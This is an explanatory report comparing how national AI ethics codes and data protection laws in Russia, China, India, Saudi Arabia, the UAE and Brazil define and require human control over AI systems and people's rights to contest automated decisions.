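# How national AI ethics codes treat human control and machine autonomy: Russia, China, India, the Gulf states and Brazil

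## The codes and what they mean by human control

Since 2019 the governments of Russia, China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil have each published or backed documents on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Almost all of these documents include some form of the demand that people stay in charge of AI systems and answer for what the systems do. This demand is very rarely law, and the documents differ in how firm it is, whom it addresses and what happens to anyone who ignores it.

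Most of the documents covered here are ethics codes, which are published sets of principles for developing and using a technology. A company can sign a code or a ministry can recommend one, but codes usually carry no legal penalties of their own. A legislature passes a statute, and regulators and judges apply it. Technical standards are more detailed than codes. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is an international standard that sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, in enough detail for an auditor to check. Firms adopt standards by choice unless a law or a customer's contract makes them compulsory. A treaty binds only the states that join it.

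In practice these kinds of document overlap. Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* covers only matters that legislation does not yet regulate, so each new Russian statute on AI narrows its scope. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) anticipate that some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures. Brazil started with a strategy in 2021 and had a bill in its Senate in 2023. A voluntary code can supply the wording of a later law, so it is worth reading closely.

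### Who wrote what, and when

According to S. A. Zakharova, an official in the Russian presidential office, Vladimir Putin told experts in 2020 to draw up ethical rules for AI, and people from science, business and government then wrote the Russian code (Pankova, 2023, *Conference Results on “National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation”*). The code appeared in October 2021. Joining is voluntary, and an industry association, the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, runs the commission that admits new members. By October 2023, on Zakharova's count, more than 250 organisations had signed, 19 of them foreign, from 16 countries.

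China's two documents come from one expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose name is translated in slightly different ways. The committee issued eight Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, which are available in English in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from a Berlin institute that studies China, the committee's seven members included executives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition firm Megvii. The second document, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), was issued on 25 September 2021. It is much more detailed, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for the people who manage, research,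 supply and use AI, but it names no enforcer or punishment.

India has two sets of AI principles, from 2021 and 2025. *Approach Document for India Part 1* (NITI Aayog, 2021), published in February 2021 by the government's policy institute, derives seven principles from the Indian Constitution and the laws under it. It covers only "narrow AI", meaning software for a specific kind of task, and leaves aside artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), published that August, deals with putting the principles into practice. Four years later the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a new drafting committee, whose Guidelines came out on 5 November 2025. The committee adapted its seven principles, or *sutras*, from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India.

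The Guidelines are not prescriptive and create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, according to the ministerial statement in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), although its headline sounds like a prohibition. Any restrictions on high-risk AI in India come from existing law, such as the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act.

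In the Gulf, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) released a first draft of its AI Ethics Principles in September 2022, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022). The final version followed a year later. It applies even to people whom AI merely affects, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, finds no AI-specific law in the country and no formal process to enact one. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* therefore overstates the Principles' status when it describes them as the country's first AI legal framework.

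Saudi Arabia may adopt firmer rules. In April 2026 SDAIA opened a one-month consultation on a draft Responsible AI Policy, which would cover government bodies, companies, non-profit groups and individuals (Digital Policy Alert, *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible AI*, 2026). In September 2026 the OECD's database of AI policies classed it as binding but also as "proposed or under development" (*Responsible AI Policy*, 2026), so the 2023 Principles remain the Saudi text to consult for now.

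The United Arab Emirates has both city and federal texts. Smart Dubai, the city's digital agency, published AI principles for Dubai in January 2019. The office of the federal minister for AI, MOCAI, later issued *AI Ethics*, a guide with eight principles. The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence dates from July 2024. KPMG's *The future of AI governance* counts twelve principles in the Charter and finds that it particularly emphasizes human oversight. KPMG is a consultancy, however, and its paper also matches the principles to the firm's own product for managing AI.

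Brazil is the exception in this group because one of its two texts comes from a legislature. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in April 2021. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

In the last column of the table, "general" means that the text's statement of scope has no limit to civilian uses.

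| Country | Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* | Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, with state backing | October 2021 | Voluntary | Civilian only |
| Russia | *AI Ethics Code* (later English edition) | As above | Apparently 2023 | Voluntary | Civilian only |
| China | Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI | Expert committee under the science ministry | 17 June 2019 | Principles without penalties | General |
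| China | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | The same committee | 25 September 2021 | Norms without penalties | General |
| India | Principles for Responsible AI | NITI Aayog | February 2021 | Policy paper | General, narrow AI only |
| India | *India AI Governance Guidelines* | Committee of the electronics and IT ministry | 5 November 2025 | Voluntary, alongside existing law | General |
| Saudi Arabia | AI Ethics Principles | SDAIA | September 2023 | Principles without a statute | General |
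| Saudi Arabia | *Responsible AI Policy* | SDAIA | Draft of April 2026 | Proposed; binding if adopted | General |
| UAE (Dubai) | AI principles | Smart Dubai | January 2019 | Voluntary | General |
| UAE | AI Ethics: Principles and Guidelines | MOCAI | 2022 | Guidance | General |
| UAE | Charter for the Development and Use of AI | Federal government | July 2024 | Principles without penalties | General |
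| Brazil | Brazilian AI Strategy | Science ministry | April 2021 | Government policy | General |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Federal Senate | Introduced May 2023, passed by the Senate December 2024 | Draft law | National defence left out |

### The two editions of the Russian code

Anyone who looks up Russia's code in English may land on either of two texts, and they are not interchangeable.

The first edition of Russia's code addresses "AI Actors", which it defines as persons, including foreign ones, who take part in the life cycle of an AI system on Russian territory or in dealings with people there. They must know and obey "the legislation of the Russian Federation" in all their work. The code lists the Russian Constitution, the National Security Strategy and the national AI strategy among its foundations.

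The later edition, *AI Ethics Code*, replaces references to Russian legislation with "national legislation" and drops the territorial limit. Its legal basis is now only the laws of the signatories' own countries and international treaties. Developers are now to help form an international school of AI instead of a "national school", and the investors they should attract no longer need to be Russian. The edition does not state whom it is for, but it was probably meant for foreign signatories. The register included 19 foreign organisations by late 2023, and a university in another country could hardly promise to follow Russian law in everything it does.

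The swap also affects the substance. Both editions say a person must always be responsible for the consequences of an AI system's work, where "person" means an individual or a legal entity that the law recognises as answerable. In the first edition that law is Russian. In the later one it is whatever law governs the signatory, so two organisations can sign the same clause and have quite different obligations. Both editions also place the use of "strong" AI ("general" AI in the later edition), meaning systems with abilities across all domains, under the control of "the state". In 2021 that plainly meant Russia, but the later edition names no country, so it could mean any state.

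Some wording also became stricter in the later edition, and some became looser. Using a system capable of purposefully causing harm is "unacceptable" in the first edition and "prohibited" in the later one. Developers first had to take "all necessary measures" to preserve people's free will, but later only "necessary measures". These look like translators' choices, and they change little because neither edition has penalties. Still, they are a reason to be wary of resting an argument on a single English word in a translated code.

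### Approving, supervising, setting goals

"Human control" can describe very different arrangements. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools) to pay its suppliers.

In the strictest arrangement, the agent prepares each payment and a clerk must approve it before any money moves. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. Formally, the control is complete, but how effective it is depends on the clerk, and someone who must approve four hundred payments in a day will soon approve them without reading.

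In a looser arrangement, with the human "on the loop", the agent makes payments on its own while the clerk watches a screen and can halt it. This safeguard works only if the clerk notices a bad payment in time, understands what is wrong with it and has the authority to stop the agent. If the agent makes fifty payments in a second, the clerk can limit the damage but cannot prevent it.

The finance director may instead set only the goal of paying everybody on time and keeping the account above a certain balance. The agent does the rest, and the director reads a monthly report. People influence the agent at the start, through its instructions, and at the end, by changing those instructions or switching it off, but they make no decisions in between.

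Human control is the power of people to direct a system, override it and shut it down. Human oversight means that people watch the system's work and can step in. Oversight is weaker, because a watcher may lack the power or the time to act. The codes use both terms, often in the same sentence, and rarely specify which of the arrangements above would satisfy them. In the Russian code, for example, the extent of human supervision depends on the system's purpose, and the code lists recording the system's operation as one example of supervision, so a company could comply by keeping a log file. The Chinese Norms go further by including a right to terminate a system "at any time", which requires a working off switch but does not require anybody to approve each step.

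Chinese policy also uses the term *kekong*, translated as "controllable". The Governance Principles list it alongside transparency, explainability and reliability as a quality of the machine, but don't specify who does the controlling. The Chinese government's 2017 AI development plan applies the same word to the development of the whole technology. MERICS quotes the plan's aim as "the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI". *Kekong* can therefore describe either a system that obeys its operator or an industry that the state can steer, and an English reader who sees only "controllable" may miss the difference.

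### Whose autonomy?

The word "autonomy" causes a similar problem because it applies to both people and machines. Machine autonomy is how far a system chooses and acts without a person approving each step. Human autonomy is a person's freedom to decide for themselves.

A homework app that does nothing until a pupil types in a question has almost no machine autonomy. Yet if the pupil stops working things out and copies the app's answers, the pupil's own autonomy suffers. Under clause 1.2 of the Russian code, developers should foresee this kind of harm, since they are to assess possible damage to "the development of human cognitive abilities". Requiring a human to approve each of the app's actions would not help, because the pupil already starts every one of them.

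Several clauses that seem to be about autonomous machines are about something else. For example, the "fully autonomous decision-making rights" in the Chinese Norms belong to humans.

### The baseline all six governments share

In addition to their national texts, all six governments have accepted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It is not a treaty, and Pankova quotes T. E. Dovgalenko, the executive secretary of Russia's UNESCO commission, as saying that applying it is voluntary.

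The Recommendation makes two commitments on human control. First, states should make sure that it is possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to natural persons or existing legal entities at every stage of an AI system's life. People may choose to cede control to AI in limited contexts because it works better, but "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Second, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems".

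This baseline is weaker than it first appears. The rule on responsibility allows every arrangement in the payments agent example, including the one where the director sets a goal and leaves. It requires only that someone other than the software answer for any harm. A legal entity can do so, which means the "human" who answers may well be a company. Only the rule on life and death limits what people may hand over, and it is qualified by the words "as a rule", with no list of exceptions.

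The Chinese Principles and Norms, the NITI Aayog paper, the Brazilian strategy and the Russian code all predate the Recommendation, the Russian code by about a month, so they were not simply derived from it. Dovgalenko says Russia started implementing the Recommendation through its own code before UNESCO had adopted it, and Zakharova calls the code a contribution to the Recommendation. It is probably safer to see the Recommendation as a statement of the views these governments found easy to agree on.

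It is still in active use. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia hosted UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics from 14 to 17 September 2026. The president of SDAIA, Abdullah al-Ghamdi, told journalists there that the point was to preserve the human role and not to slow innovation, according to *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026) in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah.

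### What counting can and cannot tell

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) sorted the contents of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, from governments, companies and other groups, into eight themes. Fairness appeared in all 36 sets, while human control of technology appeared in 69 per cent, tying for last place among the themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão, Santos and colleagues, 2023) sorted the contents of 200 guidelines under 17 principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in about four fifths of the documents. Human control was not one of the 17, so whatever the guidelines contained on the subject was spread across other headings, such as accountability and human-centredness.

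The two results are hard to compare because how common human control appears to be depends on whether the researchers treated it as a separate category. The counts still show that around 2020 human control was a frequent theme in such documents but well short of universal.

Counts of how many codes mention a theme cannot show agreement, because they record only that the theme is present, not how strongly it is stated. Under the Indian Guidelines humans should have final control "as far as possible", and under the Chinese Norms AI is "always" under human control, but a count treats the two the same. The wording can change even within a single government. By February 2026 the "final control" of the Indian text had become "meaningful control" in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary for the public, and this change would not affect a count.

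Headings can also mislead. MOCAI's guide has a section called "Human Centred AI", which opens with the principle of giving AI systems human values and making them beneficial to society. This principle describes what a system should be like, and a system could satisfy it even if nobody had the power to stop the system.

The same words can also have different political meanings in different codes. MERICS argues that "human rights" in the Chinese Governance Principles does not signal support for liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" there means stability, with collective welfare, as the Communist Party defines it, placed ahead of individual freedom. This is an outside reading by a critic of Chinese policy, and MERICS only guesses that another phrase, "human-machine harmony", may prepare the public for more monitoring. Its reading of "societal security" has better support because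 it fits what the Chinese state does, including its use of AI for mass surveillance. If MERICS is right, a Chinese and a Brazilian drafter could both write that humans must control AI, but the Chinese drafter could be thinking of the authorities and the Brazilian drafter of a person whose loan application a computer has turned down.

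## How firmly each code requires human control, and who holds it

Most of these texts state their main demand for human control in a single clause. The obligation it creates depends on its verb, its exceptions, and who is supposed to control what. Brazil's clause is part of a draft law. Courts are unlikely to interpret the others, which mainly show what a government was willing to endorse.

### Verbs and exceptions

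Under clause 3.1 of Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, AI Actors should provide "comprehensive human supervision" of any AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. They should also make it possible for a person to cancel or prevent the system's "socially and legally significant decisions and actions", but only "where reasonably applicable", so this second duty does not cover every system.

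Another difference appears only in the Russian original. Clause 3.1 uses the verb *sleduet*, roughly "ought to", while the next clause, which forbids AI Actors to hand moral choices over to a machine, uses the stronger *dolzhny*, "must". Both English editions have "should" in both places. The Russian text also distinguishes supervision from control. *Kontrol*, control, appears only in the clause on "strong" AI, where the state holds it. AI Actors owe *nadzor*, supervision, although the power to cancel a decision is also a form of control.

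Article 3 of the Norms from China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee has the firmest wording in the group: "Ensure that AI is always under human control", with no exceptions for purpose, risk or feasibility. Taken literally, this would be very hard to follow. A spam filter deletes messages while its owner is asleep, and the owner controls it only in the sense of being able to switch it off later. The committee probably meant control in this weaker sense, because the Norms also include a right to terminate a system at any time. It is also easier to leave out exceptions when nobody will enforce the rule and drafters don't expect lawsuits.

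The *India AI Governance Guidelines* state that people should have "final control" of AI systems "as far as possible", and that accountability depends on human oversight. The qualification applies to control but not to oversight. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary, which has the same title, instead uses the phrase "meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible".

"As far as possible" means that a company should give people as much of the final say as it can in every system. "Wherever possible" applies only to systems that people can control and requires nothing for the rest. "Final" and "meaningful" also differ. A clerk who approves four hundred payments a day without reading them has final control, but hardly meaningful control. The summary is stricter on this point because it uses "meaningful".

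The Guidelines are also inconsistent about how often a person should be in the loop. In the chapter on regulation, they state that governance frameworks "must" ensure that human-in-the-loop mechanisms are in place at critical decision points. Seven pages later they recommend building these mechanisms "where appropriate", and add that direct human oversight doesn't work in high-speed algorithmic trading because the trades happen too fast. For such cases they suggest circuit breakers (automatic halts), automated checks or limits built into the system. People then exercise control beforehand, when they set the limits.

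In the Emirates the wording has become vaguer over time. Dubai's 2019 principles include the sentence "AI systems will be safe, secure, and controllable by humans", according to *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The city's detailed guidelines expand only on its ethics principle, which covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, according to Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*. The sentence on control falls under the security principle, so the guidelines don't explain how to apply it.

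MOCAI's December 2022 guide repeats Dubai's sentence and adds that systems should be controllable throughout their working life, "to the extent permitted by technology". This exception covers only technical limits, so high cost alone would not excuse a company. Where a system may directly and significantly affect people's lives, "designated individuals" should be able to override it or reverse its decisions.

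The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is much less firm. Its sixth principle "emphasizes the irreplaceable value of human judgment and human oversight over AI" to correct errors and biases, but it imposes no duty and assigns oversight to nobody. KPMG's finding that the Charter particularly emphasizes oversight is therefore true only of its wording. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, the federal guidance is general and non-binding, and as of September 2025 the country had no law on the use of AI in criminal proceedings.

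The Saudi Principles of 2023 treat human oversight throughout a system's life as part of accountability. Their principle of humanity calls for designs that leave room for human choice. Neither passage gives anyone a clear power to override a system or shut it down. Lexis' *Saudi Arabia*, a legal publisher's note, describes how the final version sorts systems by risk. Ethically compliant systems with little or no risk face no restrictions, high-risk systems must undergo conformity assessments, and SDAIA does not allow systems that harm people's safety, livelihood or rights. SDAIA has since built a risk management framework on the same seven principles. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* traces the framework's general principles to Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm. In practice, the framework provides for oversight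 more than control. According to Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia*, organisations are to identify and treat risks and then keep reviewing them.

Brazil's Bill 2338, as Senator Pacheco introduced it, requires human supervision only for high-risk systems, but it sets out that duty in more detail. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its results, and interrupt it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily.

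| Text | Strength | Exception or limit | What people control | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, clause 3.1, supervision | "Should" (*sleduet*) | Extent depends on the system's purpose | Any civilian AI system | AI Actors |
| Russia, clause 3.1, cancellation | "Should" (*sleduet*) | "Where reasonably applicable" | Socially and legally significant decisions and actions | "A person" |
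| China, Norms, Article 3 | "Ensure" | None | AI in general | "Humans" |
| India, Guidelines of 2025 | "Should" | "As far as possible" | AI systems | "Humans" |
| India, summary of February 2026 | "Requires" | "Wherever possible" | AI systems | "Humans" |
| Saudi Arabia, Principles of 2023 | Should | Measures vary with the risk class | The system's whole life cycle | Not specified |
| Dubai, principles of 2019 | "Will be" | None | AI systems | "Humans" |
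| UAE, MOCAI guide of 2022 | "Should" | "To the extent permitted by technology" | Systems that make or inform significant decisions | "Humans"; "designated individuals" for overriding |
| UAE, Charter of 2024 | "Emphasizes" | None | Errors and biases | Not specified |
| Brazil, bill as introduced in 2023 | Must | High-risk systems only | The system's operation and results | Supervisors working for suppliers and operators |

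### Which human?

Most of these texts are weakest on who holds control, the last column of the table. Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a rider's account. The human in control could be the rider, the platform's manager, the labour inspector or the minister. If the manager can reinstate the rider but chooses not to, the company can truthfully claim that a human controls the system, even though the rider has no control over it.

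The Chinese Norms don't distinguish between several of these people. The rights to reject a service and to withdraw from it make sense for an individual user, but the right to terminate a system's operations has to belong to whoever runs the system. If every user held it, any passenger could shut down a metro line's signalling software. Yet the Norms use the same word, "humans", for both user and operator. The Chinese word, *renlei*, means humankind, so it doesn't identify who may shut a system down.

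The Russian code states that all AI Actors should provide supervision. These include developers, customers, data providers, operators and the people who write standards and regulations. Because the duty falls on all of them, each can reasonably assume that another is supervising. A regulator that signed the code would owe the same duty as the companies it regulates. The Chinese Norms likewise apply to "management activities", which include making policy and supervising others.

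MOCAI's guide comes closer to naming who holds control. It separates the organisation that develops a system from the one that operates it, and its "designated individuals" could be specific members of staff. Elsewhere, however, the guide says that "Humanity should retain the power to govern itself and make the final decision", which doesn't identify anyone an organisation could designate. Brazil's bill avoids this problem by placing the duty on the firms that supply or operate a system and describing what their supervisors must be able to do.

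The holders of control may also disagree. A user may want to stop a system that the company wants to keep running, or a government may order the company to change a system that both the company and its users like. None of the control clauses has a rule for resolving such conflicts. The closest provision is Article 3 of the Chinese Norms, which requires AI activities to give priority to the public interest.

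### Controllable by whom: the meaning of *kekong*

*Kekong* combines *ke* ("can") and *kong* ("control") without indicating who has control, so it can refer both to an operator's control of its own system and to the party-state's control of the whole industry.

The control clause of the Norms favours the first reading. Its heading, "Assurance of Controllability and Trustworthiness" in the English translation, contains the word *kekong*, and everything under it concerns people dealing with machines, whether accepting a service, leaving it or shutting it down. The announcement accompanying the Norms also attributes them to public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, and does not mention controlling companies.

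The evidence for the second reading comes from outside the clause. The 2017 development plan applied the word to the development of AI as a whole, which no single operator controls. In Chinese cybersecurity policy, the related phrase *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", has for years described equipment that the state trusts, often because Chinese firms make it. The MERICS analysis also supports this reading, although it discussed "societal security" and collective welfare rather than this word. So does the priority for the public interest, because in China the public interest is defined mostly by officials.

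An AI system can be under its operator's control but not the state's, or the reverse. The engineers of a video platform may be able to tune their recommendation software exactly as they wish, while officials object to what it promotes. Or a company may be unable to predict what its chatbot will write, while a ministry can have the chatbot taken offline within the hour. An official might well call that chatbot *kekong* ("controllable"), though an engineer would not.

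The first reading better describes what the Norms require from a company, but the second also fits the clause's wording. A foreign negotiator who hears a Chinese counterpart promise "controllable" AI should therefore ask which of the two meanings the counterpart intends.

### "Our own hands": India's command and its open sky

India has a milder version of the same ambiguity. On 19 February 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that people must give AI the "open sky" but "keep the command in our own hands". The official English text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), then compares AI to GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the final decision about direction to us. A newspaper report, The Statesman's *AI's command must remain in human hands* (2026), has "human hands" instead. "Our own" is less definite and could mean India's,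 since the speech also presented national sovereignty as a principle for AI.

In the same speech Modi introduced a vision called MANAV, the Hindi word for human. The letters stand for five principles: an ethical basis for AI, accountable governance, national sovereignty, access for everyone, and systems that are lawful and verifiable. Human command is not among them, and the closest is accountable governance, which Modi explained as transparent rules and "robust oversight". On sovereignty he said only that data belongs to those who generate it. The Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi's Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026), published the same day, extends sovereignty to algorithms and digital infrastructure and links it to Indian-made chips and models.

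According to the same explainer, Modi called human oversight "non-negotiable". That word is not in the official English text of the speech, and it fits badly with the Guidelines, which call for human control only as far as possible.

The GPS comparison suits software that gives advice, since the driver hears the suggestion, looks at the road and turns the wheel. It describes an AI agent that books tickets or pays a bill by itself poorly, because the agent has already acted by the time a person looks. Keeping a person in command of such systems would require an approval step or a way to undo what the agent did, and the speech includes neither.

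The "open sky" half of the remark has a firmer basis in policy. The third of the seven sutras in the Guidelines, Innovation over Restraint, reads: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Because it applies only when other things are equal, the sutra gives no reason to leave out a human reviewer if a system is clearly more dangerous without one. The clause on final control is in the second sutra, People First, and the committee included no rule about which of the seven prevails.

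The tie-breaker still affects the control clause, because someone has to decide what "as far as possible" means. A company might be able to hire people to check its recruitment software's rejections, but only by delaying its launch by six months. A cautious regulator would say that final human control was possible. But the Guidelines also advise regulators to avoid compliance-heavy regimes, and a regulator who follows that advice along with the third sutra has good grounds for letting the company launch without these checks. The Press Information Bureau's summary makes this outcome more likely, because its key takeaways reduce the sutra to a flat preference for innovation over restraint, omitting "responsible" and "all other things being equal".

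However, the committee recommends that the government require human oversight, among other safeguards, especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure. So the preference for innovation probably affects everyday software, such as recruitment tools, tutoring apps and customer service, more than power grids.

### Does "reasonably applicable" mean anything?

In August 2022, Ludmila Bogatyreva, a department head at the Russian agency Polylog, raised the most direct objection to Russia's clause. In TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, she asked what the criteria for reasonable applicability were and argued that the market needed clearer, more specific rules.

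She slightly misdescribed the clause by saying that companies must provide supervision only where it is reasonably applicable. That exception belongs to the part about cancelling decisions. The correct reading makes the code little stronger, because cancellation is the only part that gives a person power over the machine.

A defender of the clause can reply that oversight should vary with risk. A doctor ought to be able to overrule software that sets drug doses, but nobody needs to approve each brightness adjustment a phone camera makes. Clause 2.1 of the Russian code states the general principle that the effort AI Actors put into ethical questions should be proportional to the risk their systems pose. The Indian committee similarly expects only basic commitments, such as transparency reports, for low-risk uses, and extra safeguards in sensitive sectors such as health and finance.

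The reply correctly defends rules that vary, but Bogatyreva's complaint was that nobody could tell what determined how they varied. Clause 2.1 only recommends that someone develop a method for assessing risk, and until a company adopts an outside method, it judges its own system. Saudi Arabia's risk classes are an improvement because a company and an official can at least argue about which class a system belongs to. Brazil's bill goes further by listing high-risk uses.

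The body that administers the Russian code has not filled this gap either. Neznamov (2024), in *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence*, presents 42 ethical questions collected by the commission he chairs. They include whether a person should always be able to challenge a decision made with AI, and whether a doctor may ethically delegate decisions on diagnosis and treatment to AI. The book makes recommendations but describes them as a starting point for discussion rather than definitive answers.

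### One patient under each clause

Suppose a hospital's emergency department installs triage software that uses each new patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to assign one of five levels of urgency. A woman having a heart attack arrives with nausea and an aching jaw, but the software puts her at level four, and she faces a two-hour wait.

The Emirati and Indian texts come closest to having a nurse check her level before she sits down. Under MOCAI's guide, a human operator should validate and verify life-and-death decisions, but the software has not marked hers as one. If the hospital checks only the patients the software marks as urgent, it will miss her, so the guideline protects her only if a nurse verifies every level. The UAE Charter adds nothing definite. The Indian Guidelines are less demanding about which decisions need a person but more helpful about timing, because people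 should be able to review or override outputs "before they cause harm". The exception for high-speed trading does not cover the hospital, since its patients arrive minutes apart.

In Russia the hospital could satisfy the supervision duty by keeping a log of the software's work. A nurse should also be able to change the level, and this is so easy to arrange that the hospital could hardly claim it was not reasonably applicable. But the clause covers cancellation "and (or)" prevention, so a hospital may choose a system in which nurses only correct mistakes afterwards, which may be too late for this patient.

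The Chinese Norms imply a duty that the Russian clause doesn't clearly contain. If people must be able to terminate the software at any time, the department needs another way to sort patients, with paper forms and staff who still know how to use them. This backup would help if the software failed completely, but it wouldn't help a woman whom the software had sorted wrongly without anyone noticing, unless "always under human control" means that somebody looks at each result. The Norms don't specify whether it does.

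Brazil's bill, as introduced, classifies setting priorities for emergency medical care as a high-risk use of AI. A triage nurse would need the power to ignore the priority level the software assigns, and enough training to know that the level can be wrong even when it looks certain. This would make her more likely to trust her own observations when she sees the patient, although the bill does not clearly require her to see every patient. If Brazil enacts the bill with these requirements intact, it would be the only text here that legally binds the hospital.

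Saudi Arabia's approach would take effect earlier. The hospital's system would presumably count as high-risk and require a conformity assessment. A good assessment might reveal that the software underrates heart attacks without chest pain. Correcting this could save many patients, including this one, without giving the nurse on duty any new power.

Some of these results reverse if the same software is used in a rural Indian clinic that has no nurse at night. The preface to the Guidelines mentions the prospect of AI "revolutionizing diagnostics in rural healthcare", but in this clinic nobody is available to check the triage levels. Final human control is not possible in any ordinary sense, and the alternative to unsupervised triage may be no triage at all. The Indian clause would let the clinic use the software, but the Chinese clause, read strictly, would not.

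## The right to refuse, review or stop an automated decision

The control clauses in the national codes mostly concern the organisations that run AI systems. When software rejects a person's loan application or benefit claim, any control that person has comes from rights against the organisation using the software. These rights apply to automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes without a human deciding the case. Most of them come from data protection laws and are stronger than anything in the ethics codes, because people can take a breach to a regulator or a court.

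### Four powers and a refused loan

Suppose a shop assistant applies for a loan to buy a scooter, and the lender's software refuses her within seconds. The software has confused her credit file with that of another woman with the same name, who stopped repaying a debt in 2023.

A right to be told would let someone applying to a bank learn that software made the decision, and ideally why. Otherwise she may assume that a bank employee reviewed her finances and rejected her. A right to refuse would let her insist that a person decide instead. A right to review would let her ask for somebody to look at the result again. A right to halt would let her stop the software itself.

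Telling an applicant that a decision is automated doesn't get her the loan, but she can hardly use her other rights without knowing it. It is easy to miss the chance to use the right to refuse, because few people object to a quick automated decision until they see that it went against them. Review comes after the harm is done, which matters less for a scooter loan than for emergency surgery. As with the metro line's signals, not every customer can have the power to stop the system.

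### China: refusing a decision made only by software

China's 2021 Norms include rights to refuse AI and to halt it. They also call on suppliers to help vulnerable groups and "provide appropriate alternatives as necessary" (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). This could mean a staffed counter for a customer who cannot use an app. But the Norms carry no penalties, so an applicant who is turned down needs stronger protection.

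Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) lets people request clarification from a company when an automated decision may significantly affect their rights and interests. They can also refuse to let the company decide "only through automated decision making". The law's definition of automated decision-making includes analysis of a person's credit status, so these rights extend to loans.

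Because the right covers decisions made "only" by automated means, a lender can argue that it no longer applies once an employee has glanced at the software's answer and pressed a button. The law doesn't set a minimum for what the employee must do or specify what follows a refusal. The natural reading is that a person then decides the case, but a lender might prefer to drop the application. Article 16 forbids companies to turn away customers for withholding consent to the use of their data, except where the service requires the data, and a lender will reasonably reply that it cannot lend money without looking at a credit history.

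Chinese consumers can opt out of personalised advertising more easily than they can contest an automated loan refusal. A company that automatically selects information or advertisements for individuals must also offer options that ignore their personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse.

A Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 October 2025 adds security requirements for the algorithms used in automated decisions and for how companies prepare the personal data, according to MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025). These duties fall on companies and may improve decisions without giving anyone a new right to contest them.

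### Brazil: the missing reviewer

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of August 2018 originally gave people the right to have a human (a "natural person") review decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 20 explicitly included decisions that define someone's credit profile.

Brazil's data protection law lost its requirement for a human reviewer before it took effect. In December 2018 President Michel Temer deleted the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law but lapses unless Congress confirms it. In the 2019 bill that became Law 13,853, Congress restored the requirement but would have let the data protection authority adjust it to the size of an organisation and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019, arguing that human review would make the business models of many companies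 unworkable, especially start-ups, and would harm credit analysis and the supply of loans. Congress let the veto stand.

People in Brazil can demand a review of an automated decision, but a program may carry out the review, even the same one that made the decision. They can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision. A company may withhold these as trade secrets, but the data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination.

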